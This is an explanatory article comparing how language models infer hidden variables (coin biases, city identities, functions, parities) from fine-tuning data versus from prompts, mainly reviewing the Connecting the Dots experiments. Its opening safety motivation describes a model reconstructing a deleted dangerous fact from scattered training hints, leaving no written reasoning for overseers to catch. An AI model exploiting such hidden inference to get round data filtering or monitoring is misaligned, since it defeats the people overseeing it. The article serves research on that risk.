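# Learning a hidden variable from fine-tuning or from the prompt: inductive out-of-context reasoning compared with in-context learning

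## Two ways to give a model the same evidence

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is the ability of a language model to infer a hidden value from many training documents, none of which states it, and to use that value later without those documents in the prompt. In the more familiar in-context learning, a user puts examples in the prompt and the model adapts to them as it responds. The two methods can produce different results from the same evidence. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that training beat prompting on all five of their tasks. In later experiments on other material, prompting did better or the two tied.

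Safety concerns motivated the comparison. A developer can remove a dangerous fact from a training corpus, such as a step in the synthesis of a pathogen, and still leave hints of it in ordinary laboratory protocols. If a model can piece the fact together from those hints during training, deleting it was not enough, and there may be no written reasoning for anyone to catch. One simple precaution would be to put the suspect documents into a prompt and ask the model what follows from them. Whether this gives any warning depends on how closely the model's inferences from the prompt match those it would make from training.

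### Weights, prompts and a coin

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Developers first train a model on an enormous general corpus (pretraining). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the text that actually came next. The training text isn't kept with the model afterwards, so it affects later output only through the changed weights.

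A prompt is the text that a user gives to a trained model. It affects the output as an input to the computation but doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when it is removed. In-context learning is adaptation to examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning without training* that models can learn patterns this way that they did not see in training.

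Now take a coin that lands heads seven times in ten. Nobody tells the model so. All it gets is records of single flips, each in a document of its own: a line or two of Python code that flips a coin with the arbitrary name KLS, followed by the result, H or T. The coin's bias of 0.7 is a latent variable, a hidden value that shapes many observations and appears in none of them. A single record says very little about it, since a fair coin also lands heads half the time. (Treutlein and colleagues used coins like this one, with biases of 0.7 and 0.8, for one of their five tasks.)

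It is worth seeing why fine-tuning on such records could teach anything about 0.7 at all. Suppose the model gives heads a probability p. The training program charges it −log p whenever the record shows heads and −log(1 − p) whenever it shows tails, so over many flips the average charge is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

This loss is smallest where 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.7. A model that minimises its training loss will therefore give heads a probability of 0.7, though that figure occurs nowhere in the data. The procedure does not require the model to be able to say "0.7" or to use the number sensibly.

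### The setting in symbols

Treutlein and colleagues describe a task by a latent state z and two processes that depend on it. The first process produces the training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, which make up the dataset D. The second produces the evaluation questions Q. For the coin, z is the bias, D is the set of single flips, and Q might be a request to place a bet. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z from D. Answering them also requires knowledge from pretraining, such as what a bet is.

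Given D and Q there are two routes to an answer. Write θ₀ for the weights before any of this begins.

- **Fine-tuning.** Train the model on d₁, …, dₙ as separate documents, which turns θ₀ into new weights θ(D). Then ask Q with no document in the prompt. The answer comes from p(answer | Q; θ(D)), and the model on this route is the fine-tuned model.
- **Prompting.** Leave θ₀ alone. Join the documents end to end, put Q after them, and read the answer from p(answer | d₁, …, dₙ, Q; θ₀). This is the prompted model, and each document in its prompt is one shot.

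Treutlein and colleagues did not let the prompted model use chain of thought, that is, write out intermediate reasoning before it answered. With chain of thought, the model might count the heads among the coin flips in its prompt. The fine-tuned model could not do this even if it wrote out its reasoning, because its prompt contains no flips. Allowing chain of thought on the prompt side would therefore make the comparison partly a measure of the benefit of having the records in the prompt.

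A model does inductive out-of-context reasoning if, after training on a dataset D of many indirect observations of z, it infers z and applies it to questions like Q. The reasoning is out of context because the observations appear only in the training data, not in the prompt at test time.

### Induction and deduction

The reasoning is called "inductive" because the model has to pool many observations, and the coin example lets us calculate how many. Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.7 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand, and someone must decide which from n flips. The best rule is to choose 0.8 if the number of heads reaches a certain threshold. This rule is sometimes wrong, because a 0.7 coin can land heads unusually often. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes 122 flips to bring the chance of error below 10%, and 200 to bring it below 5%. With 122 flips, the threshold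 is 92 heads. So a model that reliably tells the two coins apart after training on documents that each record one flip must somehow have combined weak evidence from more than a hundred of them.

The older use of "out-of-context reasoning" refers to deduction from facts stated in the training data. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One document might state that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. The researchers then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German. To reply in German, the model has to combine the two facts, which is difficult because the prompt hardly points to them. The models failed under ordinary fine-tuning, and only partly succeeded at this two-fact version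 after the researchers added many paraphrases of each description to the training data.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, also use the term in the deductive sense, for drawing out implications by associating concepts. They add that models associate concepts even when no causal link connects them, which leads to false conclusions as well as true ones. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, study another variety, inference to the best explanation. A model learns in training that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, then has to infer from a conversation in German that the speaker is Pangolin. GPT-4o identified Pangolin but struggled to name the other two chatbots in the test.

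The difference between induction and deduction matters when comparing fine-tuning with prompting. A deductive problem states its premises, and a prompt places them close together. The coin problem has no stated premises, so even when a prompt contains all the flips, the model still has to estimate the coin's bias from them. A result about one kind of problem may therefore not carry over to the other and would need to be checked separately.

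### Three things a model might be able to do

Once a model has been fine-tuned on its flips, researchers could test at least three separate things, which a single score may not distinguish.

| Ability | Example with the coin KLS | What a good answer takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the training task | Give the output of code that flips KLS | Producing H about 70% of the time |
| Answering a downstream question | Bet either 25 or 75 on heads, to win or lose that amount | Using the coin's lean in a decision |
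| Answering a reflection question | Say whether KLS landed heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips | Stating the bias itself |

Fine-tuning directly rewards the first. The fine-tuning file contains no bets and no questions about the value of the bias, so to succeed at either, the model must generalise to a kind of question it never trained on. A model could learn to produce H exactly seven times in ten and still be unable to state that rate when asked, much as a person may ride a bicycle well and be unable to say which way they steer to begin a left turn.

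The exact line between the second and third rows is partly a matter of convention. In the coin task, Treutlein and colleagues use "reflection" only for questions about the exact bias. They classify "is this coin fair?" and "is heads more likely?" separately, because a model can answer these correctly from the direction of the bias alone.

There is evidence that models that are better at naming a latent variable from the prompt are not always better at using it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models a series of 50 film ratings by an unknown user who belonged to one of four types, with the titles and genres replaced by neutral labels. At each step they asked which type the user was and how that user would rate another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but they did not reliably predict the rating better.

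### What an ideal reasoner would do

Why expect the two routes to agree in the first place? The reason comes from probability theory. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a prior, a probability for each possible value of z, and updates it on the evidence. If the documents are independent of one another once z is fixed, as coin flips are, then

p(z | D) ∝ p(z) × p(d₁ | z) × p(d₂ | z) × … × p(dₙ | z).

The result is the posterior. The reasoner answers Q by taking the answer each value of z implies and averaging these answers, weighted by the posterior probability of each value.

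Neither the order nor the grouping of the factors changes their product. The reasoner can therefore read the documents one at a time over a month, keeping only the current posterior and discarding each document, or read them all just before the question. Either way, it arrives at the same p(z | D) and gives the same answer.

If the coin's bias is either 0.7 or 0.8, and both are equally likely at first, seven heads in ten flips raise the probability of 0.7 from 50% to only about 57%. Seventy heads in a hundred raise it to about 94%. If instead every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the best estimate of the bias after n flips with h heads is (1 + h)/(2 + n), which gives about 0.70 for seventy in a hundred. Neither calculation depends on how the flips arrived.

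*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026), a preprint, makes this point for actual models. It measures the value of a dataset, whether in the context or in the weights, by the number of bits it saves a model in predicting the answers to new questions. Both routes have the same maximum value in expectation. A route reaches that maximum only if its predictions match the true posterior predictive, the distribution over answers that a perfectly informed Bayesian would give after seeing D. The expected difference in value between the routes is therefore the difference in how far their predictions are from that distribution. A route can fall short because the model fails to keep some of the documents' information, or because it keeps the information but fails to use it when answering.

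When the fine-tuned model and the prompted model get the same data, any gap between them must come from how the model learns by each route, not from the evidence. The gap doesn't show whether the better route works well, since both may fall far below the best possible performance.

Direct measurements show that prompted models depart from Bayesian inference. The idea that in-context learning is a kind of Bayesian inference goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they argued that a model can learn to infer the hidden concept its examples share because pretraining documents have such concepts running through them. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* by putting real coin flips in the prompt. Every model they tried favoured heads before seeing any flips.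 As flips came in, the predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though a version of the rule in which older flips gradually count for less fit best. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions must not depend on that order, and they found that models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated a condition that follows from this.

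The two findings agree more than their titles suggest. A learner that gives older flips less weight is sensitive to the order of the flips, which is a mistake when the coin's bias never changes. In their own coin test, Samanta and colleagues also found that smaller models' estimates stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates were often too close to 0 or 1. The smaller models' estimates could also differ visibly depending on whether the flips arrived one per turn of a conversation or all in a single prompt, a difference that would not affect an ideal reasoner's estimate.

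All of this assumes equal data, which is hard to arrange. A prompt has a limited length, whereas a fine-tuning file can hold tens of thousands of documents. Training programs also often go through the same file several times. An ideal reasoner would count a repeated record once, but each pass changes a model's weights again. The argument from the ideal reasoner applies fully only to a data-matched comparison, in which both routes receive the same examples in the same number. If the fine-tuned model has seen far more flips, some of its lead may be due to the extra flips.

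## The 2024 experiment and its overall result

*Connecting the Dots*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, mainly tested whether language models can do inductive out-of-context reasoning at all. The comparison with prompting was a preliminary check. Treutlein and colleagues designed the tasks, questions and training files for fine-tuning, then reused them for the prompted model. Many of the possible objections to the comparison follow from this reuse.

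### The five tasks

In each task, the training documents show one narrow kind of prediction, but most test questions ask for something else that depends on the same latent variable.

| Task | A typical training document | Latent variable | Fine-tuning documents relevant to one question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney, given as 16,900 km | Which real city it is (Paris) | 5,045 |
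| Coins | Code that flips the coin KLS, then H or T | The coin's bias | 1,500, each used four times |
| Functions | Code that applies a function with a random name to 19, then the output 6 | What the function does (divide by 3 and round down) | About 5,000 |
| Mixture of Functions | Three numbers, each followed by the output of the same unnamed function | The pair of functions in use, such as x − 1 and 3x | 6,000 |
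| Parity Learning | Code that adds several named variables, each 0 or 1, then 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even | The value of each variable | 32,000 |

Most training files covered several latent variables at once: five cities, four coins, nineteen functions or eight binary variables. The names were arbitrary, so a model couldn't know from pretraining what they stood for. The Mixture of Functions task used no names. Each document drew on one of two hidden functions, and nothing in the text indicated that there were two. Treutlein and colleagues added this task because a name might make the problem easier by giving the model something to attach the hidden value to.

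### Fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface

The researchers trained the models through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which trains a customer's copy of a model on OpenAI's own machines. They could choose settings such as the number of passes through the training file and a multiplier on the size of each weight change, but they couldn't inspect the weights or see which training algorithm OpenAI used.

Every document was a short chat. The user's message contained the question, such as the beginning of a sentence about a distance, and the assistant's message the answer. Training adjusted the weights to make the answers more probable, but not the questions. The researchers varied the wording of the documents, or the syntax of the code, so that the model wouldn't just learn one template. They wrote four of the five tasks as Python code because that format had worked better in early trials.

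The researchers fine-tuned between 10 and 24 copies of GPT-3.5 per task, varying the data and usually the names from copy to copy, and then asked each copy the test questions. A copy's score on a question was the probability it gave to the correct answer. When the answer was longer than one token, they estimated this probability by sampling repeatedly.

The training files contained no examples of the test questions, except for one kind of question in Functions that asks for the result of combining two functions, either by adding their outputs or by feeding the output of one into the other. GPT-3.5 did poorly on these questions without training on similar ones, so the researchers trained it on combinations of eight of the functions and tested it on combinations of the other eleven, leaving out functions that return true or false.

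### The prompted runs

To test in-context learning, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions without their fine-tuning, placing 10, 100 or 200 of the fine-tuning documents before each question. The documents kept their chat format, so a 200-shot prompt in Locations had 401 messages: 200 questions about City 50337, 200 answers, and the test question.

In Locations, the researchers generally chose only documents about the city in question, favoring comparisons with the most populous known cities, which they expected to be the most informative. In Functions, they used only documents about the functions mentioned in the question. In Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, they drew documents at random, which is reasonable because any document in the file could bear on the answer. Because of the ban on chain of thought, the model had to answer immediately after reading the documents.

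### What counts as better than guessing

A model may give the right answer without having learned it from fine-tuning. For example, GPT-3.5 might sometimes define an unknown function as x + 14 regardless of its training. Models that haven't been fine-tuned are a poor baseline because they often refuse to answer questions about names they have never seen, which would lower their scores for a reason unrelated to the latent variable. For most questions, the researchers therefore shuffled the names to create a baseline that was harder to beat.

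Take the nineteen functions. Write p(j | i) for the probability that a model, when asked about the i-th name, gives the definition of the j-th function. The model's score is the average of p(i | i), the probability of the right definition for each name. The baseline keeps the same target definition and asks about a name drawn at random, so in effect it averages p(j | i) over all nineteen names and all nineteen definitions:

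baseline = (1/19²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ p(j | i).

If the model always answers with one of the nineteen definitions, the probabilities for each name add up to 1, so the double sum is 19 and the baseline is 1/19, or about 5%. A model that had learned the list of functions, but not which name goes with which function, would also score about 5%, so a model must match names to functions to beat the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues point out that irrelevant answers lower the baseline, which makes it easier to beat.

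This method doesn't fit every question. For multiple-choice questions about cities, where refusal is less of a problem, the researchers used the untrained model instead. In Mixture of Functions, which has no names to shuffle, they measured how readily the models chose any two of the five available functions.

### The overall result

The researchers compared the two routes by averaging the scores over all the test questions in each task, a measure they call crude. The prompted model's average was lower than the fine-tuned models' on all five tasks. On Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, the prompted model essentially failed to beat its baseline. On the two function tasks it beat the baseline, but by less than the fine-tuned models did.

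Some results differed from the averages. For example, the prompted model did better than the fine-tuned models at feeding the output of one function into another, even though the fine-tuned models had been trained on such combinations with other functions.

Increasing the number of documents in the prompt from 10 to 200 improved performance slightly or not at all, and in Mixture of Functions the scores fell as the prompt grew. A learner estimating a hidden value would normally do better with more evidence, so this suggests that GPT-3.5 was making little use of the documents as evidence.

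### Unequal amounts of evidence

The most visible inequality is the number of examples. The prompted model was given at most 200, while the fine-tuned models were trained on 1,500 to 32,000 relevant to any one question, or 7.5 to 160 times as many. This favours fine-tuning, because more evidence should help.

Treutlein and colleagues reply that a shortage of documents probably doesn't explain why the prompted model did worse, because its results barely changed between 10 and 200 shots. Calculating how much evidence the tasks require gives this argument some support. In Parity Learning, each document gives one equation, modulo 2, in eight unknowns. Eight independent equations determine every value, and 200 random documents will almost certainly include eight independent ones. Two hundred coin flips are also enough to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 fairly reliably, and a few input–output pairs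 identify most of the simple functions. So the prompts mostly held enough information, but the model didn't extract it.

The reply is weaker as a prediction of how the models would have done with a longer prompt. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven openly available models on prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The models improved steadily at classification with more examples, but on science questions and symbolic reasoning some gained while others barely changed. The function and parity tasks look more like symbolic reasoning than classification. On tasks like these, one model's failure to improve over some range of prompt lengths is little evidence of how another model would do, or how the same model would do with thousands of examples.

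It is also unknown how fine-tuning would have done with only 200 examples. In Parity Learning, the training program updated the weights once for every 64 documents, so 32,000 documents gave 500 updates. At the same settings, one pass through 200 documents would give about three. Three updates probably wouldn't have taught the model much, although more passes or larger weight changes might have helped. The researchers did not look for the smallest number of examples that works, leaving that to later research. Because their result compares a large fine-tuning file with a short prompt, it doesn't show which method works better with only 200 documents. Later experiments with equal data give more direct evidence.

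### A short context window and an older snapshot

The limit of 200 shots came from GPT-3.5's context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is retiring, a November 2023 update gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a default window of 16,000 tokens. Two hundred documents fit in that window if they average no more than about 80 tokens each, but 5,000 function documents would need about 200,000 tokens even at 40 tokens each. The limit put the prompted model at a disadvantage if longer prompts would have helped it, which the researchers could not test with a window of this size.

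The context window caused a second mismatch. For both function tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but its window was too small for 200 examples, so they ran the prompts on a January 2024 version. Any gap on these tasks may partly reflect differences between the two versions. It is unclear which method this favours, because the newer version might be better at learning from prompts, but OpenAI could also have made changes that left it worse at these particular questions.

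A stronger model would probably have improved the results from prompting, which by itself would have narrowed the gap. Treutlein and colleagues report, without figures, that prompting worked better across the board with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 in preliminary experiments. But fine-tuned GPT-4 also beat fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they tried both, so the fine-tuning results would have improved too.

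### No written reasoning

Neither the fine-tuned model nor the prompted model could use chain of thought, but only the prompted model had documents in its context to work through. In Parity Learning, the restriction may have greatly hurt its performance. A person solving eight equations in eight unknowns would write down intermediate steps, but GPT-3.5 had to produce the answer without any.

Smaller models can also have trouble learning parities from a prompt. In an experiment in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) were trained on parity problems over ten-bit strings. In each problem, the network has to work out from examples in its prompt which bits count towards the parity. This is mathematically close to Parity Learning, since both require solving linear equations modulo 2. Without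 chain of thought, the networks struggled as the number of problems grew, even when they were tested on the same problems as in training with new bit strings. Since these networks struggled despite being trained specifically for this kind of task, it is not very surprising that GPT-3.5, which wasn't, failed to learn parities from a prompt.

Treutlein and colleagues agree that prompting with chain of thought deserves its own study, but they banned it here because they wanted to study what models can infer without it. *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a later primer by the same research group, includes the absence of chain of thought in its description of the ability. The ban is fair when comparing which route lets a model infer the latent variable without writing anything down, but it is a serious handicap when estimating how much a developer could learn by showing the documents to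 a model, since the developer could let the model reason at length.

### Tasks and settings chosen for fine-tuning

Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks and questions to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. This choice favours fine-tuning in the comparison with prompting. If fine-tuning and prompting each do well on some tasks and badly on others, for partly unrelated reasons, then prompting will tend to do worse on tasks chosen because fine-tuning does well on them, even if the two are equally good on average over all tasks.

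The choice of cities is an example of this selection. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even when the training file included distances to nearby Turkish towns. Because of these errors, the researchers used only five very well-known cities. This change may also have helped the prompted model, if it was similarly biased towards famous places.

The researchers also put more effort into optimizing fine-tuning than prompting. They chose the training settings after trial runs on GPT-3.5, and the multiplier on the weight changes ranged from 1 for Coins to 10 for Locations and Parity Learning. They tried many wordings of one question about a coin's exact bias and kept the one that seemed to work slightly better. They made no comparable effort to raise the prompted model's scores by improving the prompts, which they could have done by, for instance, adding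 an instruction to look for a hidden value that the examples share.

The researchers acknowledge both points and say they make the prompted model's poor performance less surprising. They still consider the result notable because it shows that the tasks are hard for GPT-3.5 and that matching the surface pattern of the examples is unlikely to solve them. They also take it as a sign that the fine-tuned models had worked out the latent values during training, though this inference depends on how fine-tuning and in-context learning work inside the model.

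### Scoring choices on both sides

A few evaluation choices favoured in-context learning. In Locations and Parity Learning, the researchers ran 10, 100 and 200 shots and reported the best score. Picking the highest of three noisy scores inflates it a little, and the fine-tuned models' scores were not selected this way. The careful selection of documents in Locations should also have helped the prompted model.

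In the overall comparison, one adjustment to the Parity Learning scores helped the fine-tuned models. After training on thousands of documents with 0 or 1 as the answer, these models often replied with a number when a question called for "True" or "False". The researchers ignored such invalid replies and rescaled the probabilities of the valid ones to add up to 1. A model that gave 40% to the right answer, 10% to the wrong one and 50% to invalid replies would therefore score 80%. The prompted model seldom replied in the wrong form, so it gained much less. Treutlein and colleagues explain that without the rescaling, a model that had learned the variables could score below one that was guessing in the correct form. The adjustment is a reasonable way to measure what a model knows, but it overstates how often someone would get a usable answer.

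### How far the result reaches

Most of these inequalities favour fine-tuning, and this experiment doesn't show how large the gap would have been without them. In a footnote, Treutlein and colleagues say they are not suggesting that out-of-context reasoning will beat in-context learning in general, and that they are mainly interested in whether models can do it at all. The relevant comparison for that question is between the fine-tuned models and their baselines, which doesn't depend on the quality of the prompts.

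The researchers were also cautious about the fine-tuned models. Results varied a lot between runs and with the wording of the questions, and the models failed to learn some of the functions. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety, where the reasoning would have to be much more complex and the evidence would be mixed in with many irrelevant documents.

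The GPT-3.5 versions that the researchers fine-tuned are now obsolete. OpenAI gives shutdown dates of September 2024 for the version used on the function tasks, September 2026 for the one used on coins, and 23 October 2026 for the one used on cities and parities. The October date also applies to fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Researchers who want to repeat the fine-tuning side will need another company's service or a model with public weights. Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned one such public model, Meta's Llama 3, on the parity task alone, and it too beat the baseline.

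## Five hidden variables, task by task

A prompted model can fail one of these tasks because the documents in its prompt hold too little evidence to settle the hidden value, or because they hold enough and the model doesn't use it. The score looks the same in both cases, so it helps to know how many documents an ideal Bayesian reasoner would need. Treutlein and colleagues worked this out for one question about coins. The other estimates in this section are not theirs, but they follow from the rules they used to generate the documents. For nearly every question, 200 documents are enough, and for many, ten are enough.

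### Cities

In the training documents, Paris is called City 50337. One document contains a question about the distance in kilometres between Santiago and City 50337, with the answer 11,800. Another contains a question about which direction City 50337 lies from Kinshasa, with the answer north. For each hidden city, the researchers picked 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, asked about both distance and direction, and worded each question in five ways, which makes 5,000 documents. The other 45 documents compare the hidden cities with each other. Every document and test question also included an instruction explaining that a GPS company gives the world's cities numerical codes, so the models did not have to guess what kind of thing City 50337 was.

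Three exact distances to known cities are enough on their own to locate the hidden city, unless the known cities all lie on the same great circle. The first distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around one known city. The second gives another circle, which generally crosses the first at two points, and the third distance determines which of the two is correct.

The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km in either direction to each distance, converted about half of the distances to miles, and rounded them all to the nearest hundred. This turns each circle into a band about 400 km wide.

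Suppose the only candidates are Paris and London, which are 344 km apart. If the known city lies on the line through both, its distances to them differ by 344 km, and one noisy recorded distance will rule out the wrong candidate 344/400 of the time, or 86%. If the known city lies at right angles to that line, the two distances are nearly equal and the recorded distance is useless. Averaged over all directions, and ignoring the rounding, one recorded distance rules out the wrong candidate about 55% of the time. After four, the wrong candidate remains possible only about 4% of the time. The shortest prompt, with ten documents, contains about five distances, which is usually enough to separate two neighbouring capitals.

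Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 learned the distances fairly well. For known cities that weren't in its training file but were at distances similar to those it had trained on, its typical error was 283 km. It did worse on cities within 2,000 km, possibly because it had trouble giving distances shorter than those in training. When the researchers asked which city the code stood for, without giving options, it named the right one 56% of the time, not counting refusals. A model that knew the five hidden cities but not which code stood for which would score 20%.

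In the multiple-choice questions, untrained models tended to pick whichever country lay in the middle of the others on the map, so they could have guessed France if the other options were its own neighbours. The researchers used other neighbours of Belgium instead. They also asked about food, which requires the model to get from the code to the country and then to a dish. When the wrong options were dishes from nearby countries, the fine-tuned models gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five options.

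Prompted GPT-3.5 did not beat its baseline on these questions. An ideal reasoner could answer them from a handful of distances, so a lack of evidence can't be the main reason it failed.

The researchers also gave the prompts to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. To save money, they tested it only on predicting distances and on the questions without options. It did better than prompted GPT-3.5 but worse than fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 but not GPT-4o, so the comparison with fine-tuning is between two different models. The result shows that a stronger model can do better with the same kind of prompt, but it doesn't show how large the gap between prompting and fine-tuning would be for GPT-4o.

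On this task, the fine-tuned model confused Ankara with Istanbul. The cities are about 350 km apart, almost as far as Paris and London, and the error never exceeds 200 km before rounding. An ideal reasoner could therefore normally rule out Istanbul from a few records, and sometimes from just one, however strong its prior preference for Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the model's mistake to a pretraining bias towards well-known places. The model could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% is therefore a result for five famous cities, and the result for a hidden village would probably have been much worse.

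### Coins

The researchers wrote 15 variants of the coin document, the simplest of which prints the result of a flip. In another, the code defines a function that returns "success" if the coin KLS matches a bet and "fail" if it doesn't, then bets on heads, so "fail" means that the coin landed tails. With 15 variants, four coins and two outcomes, there are only 120 distinct documents, and the biases appear only in how often each document occurs. In every training file, two of the coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails by the same amount. The biased coins landed on their favoured side with probability 0.7 in half of the files and 0.8 in the other half.

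The researchers calculated that telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 takes 122 flips, far more than ten. With ten flips, the best rule is to guess 0.8 after eight or more heads and 0.7 otherwise. A coin with a bias of 0.8 lands heads at least eight times in 68% of cases, and a coin with a bias of 0.7 lands heads fewer than eight times in 62% of cases, so the rule is right about 65% of the time.

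Other questions about the coins take much less evidence to answer. Extending the same calculation to two of these questions gives the following chances that an ideal reasoner answers correctly when both possibilities are equally likely at first.

| What the reasoner must decide | 10 flips | 100 flips | 200 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the bias is 0.7 towards heads or towards tails | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
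| Whether the coin is fair or has a bias of 0.7 | 74% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.8 | 65% | 88% | 95% |

Prompted GPT-3.5 essentially failed the whole coin task. Too few flips would explain a poor score on the last row at ten shots, but not a failure to say which side a coin favours, or a failure at any of the three with 200 flips of the coin in question.

Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions that depend on which side the coin favours, such as whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads. It failed to tell biased coins from fair ones, even though 1,500 flips per coin were more than enough to do so. Fine-tuned GPT-4 did very well on both kinds of question.

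When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every fine-tuned model preferred 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. But the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. From the probability each model gave to 0.8, the researchers could tell which bias it had trained on for 22 of the 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. Random guessing would get at least 22 of 24 right about once in 56,000 attempts. The result is slightly weaker if the researchers chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing the probabilities, but it is still good evidence that the exact bias affected the models. It would be of little use to someone with only one such model, because the model would prefer 0.8 in either case.

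The researchers also asked the models to write Python code for a coin, including its probability of heads, and accepted any answer within 0.1 of the true value. Scores on this question and on the choice between 0.7 and 0.8 were low, though above the baseline, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

One reason may be that the models had learned the wrong biases. Treutlein and colleagues expected them to learn roughly the true frequency of heads, which minimises the training loss. Instead, the models gave heads an average probability of about 0.82 for coins with a bias of 0.7, and about 0.97 for coins with a bias of 0.8. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because even if a model memorised the training file, the 0.7 coins in it land heads only seven times in ten. The researchers guess that the cause may be OpenAI's earlier training of these models on human feedback, which tends to make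 a model's probabilities more extreme. They also suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may include an undisclosed step with the same effect.

A model that produces heads 82% of the time and gives the bias as 0.8 is wrong about the data but describes its own behavior almost correctly. The researchers therefore rescored the answers, treating the learned biases as the correct ones. The results were inconclusive because the multiple-choice scores didn't change, while the scores for written code fell for GPT-3.5 and rose for GPT-4.

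Later work shows that coin flips in the prompt can affect other models. Gupta and colleagues found that three flips brought the next-flip predictions of openly available models noticeably closer to the coin's bias, though the predictions still didn't match it after 100 flips. Stating the bias in the prompt worked less well. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Larger models in the Pythia family, a series of similarly built models in many sizes, were no better at using the flips. But Samanta and colleagues tested more recent models with up to 100 flips and found that the larger ones did distinguish more clearly between coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

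Both groups measured the probability of the next flip, which is the training task, and didn't ask the models to state the bias. Their results therefore don't show that a prompted model would now pass the questions that GPT-3.5 failed. The larger models that Samanta and colleagues tested overshot the true bias, much as fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did. All seven of their models had gone through instruction training, which would fit the first of the two guesses, but nobody has tested whether the overshooting has the same cause in both cases.

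### Parities

A parity document imports four variables (RDLLW, UHYCS, WQQKG and ZAQMU), combines them, and prints 1, so an odd number of the four equal 1. You can't learn anything about any single variable from this document alone, because RDLLW could be 0 or 1 and the other three could make the total odd either way. The coin task is easier in this respect, because every flip shifts the estimate a little.

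The documents become informative when a reader combines them. Take three variables and the following three sums, all modulo 2, so that an even sum counts as 0 and an odd sum as 1:

X1 + X2 = 1

X2 + X3 = 0

X1 + X2 + X3 = 1

Substituting the second equation, X2 + X3 = 0, into the third leaves X1 = 1. The first equation then gives X2 = 0, and the second gives X3 = 0. Finding any of the three values requires combining equations.

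The actual task has eight variables. Ten random documents include eight independent equations (none follows from the others) about two-thirds of the time, and twenty documents almost always do.

Some documents are even easier because a variable that occurs twice cancels out modulo 2. The researchers drew four, five or six variables for each document and allowed repeats, so a document might add A, B, B, C and C, which leaves only the value of A. If the three lengths are equally common, about 6% of the documents reduce to a single variable in this way, or about a dozen in a prompt with 200 documents.

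Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, whether the question was in Python or in English. This average could come from a probability of about 80% for each of the eight variables, or from 100% for five of them and a chance-level 50% for the other three, which would average 81%.

The fine-tuned models could use the values too. The researchers asked them to insert a value into text, to divide it by three, and to choose between two words depending on whether the variable was 1. Because the models tended to reply with 0 or 1, the researchers put worked examples in the prompt for several of these questions. The examples used other variables, whose values the prompt stated, so the models still had to recall the hidden values from training. They beat their baseline on every kind of question.

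The prompted model scored about 60% overall. Even with 200 documents in its prompt, it couldn't do the training task of predicting the answer to another sum of the same sort. So the unfamiliar form of the test questions can't be the only reason it failed.

The 60% and 80% scores can't be compared directly to judge how much less the prompted model learned, because they cover different questions and have different baselines. The 80% is only for stating a variable's value. The researchers calculated the shuffled-name baseline separately for each method. With two valid answers that are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores 50%. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had baselines below 50% on some questions because it sometimes gave invalid replies, such as 1 where the correct form was "num_1".

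A baseline can also be above 50%. Four of the eight variables were 1 and four were 0, so 16 of the 28 possible pairs have different values. If every pair is equally likely to come up, a model that always answers "not equal" would be right about 57% of the time, so a score near 60% is possible without any learning. The prompted model scored below its own baseline on almost all the questions.

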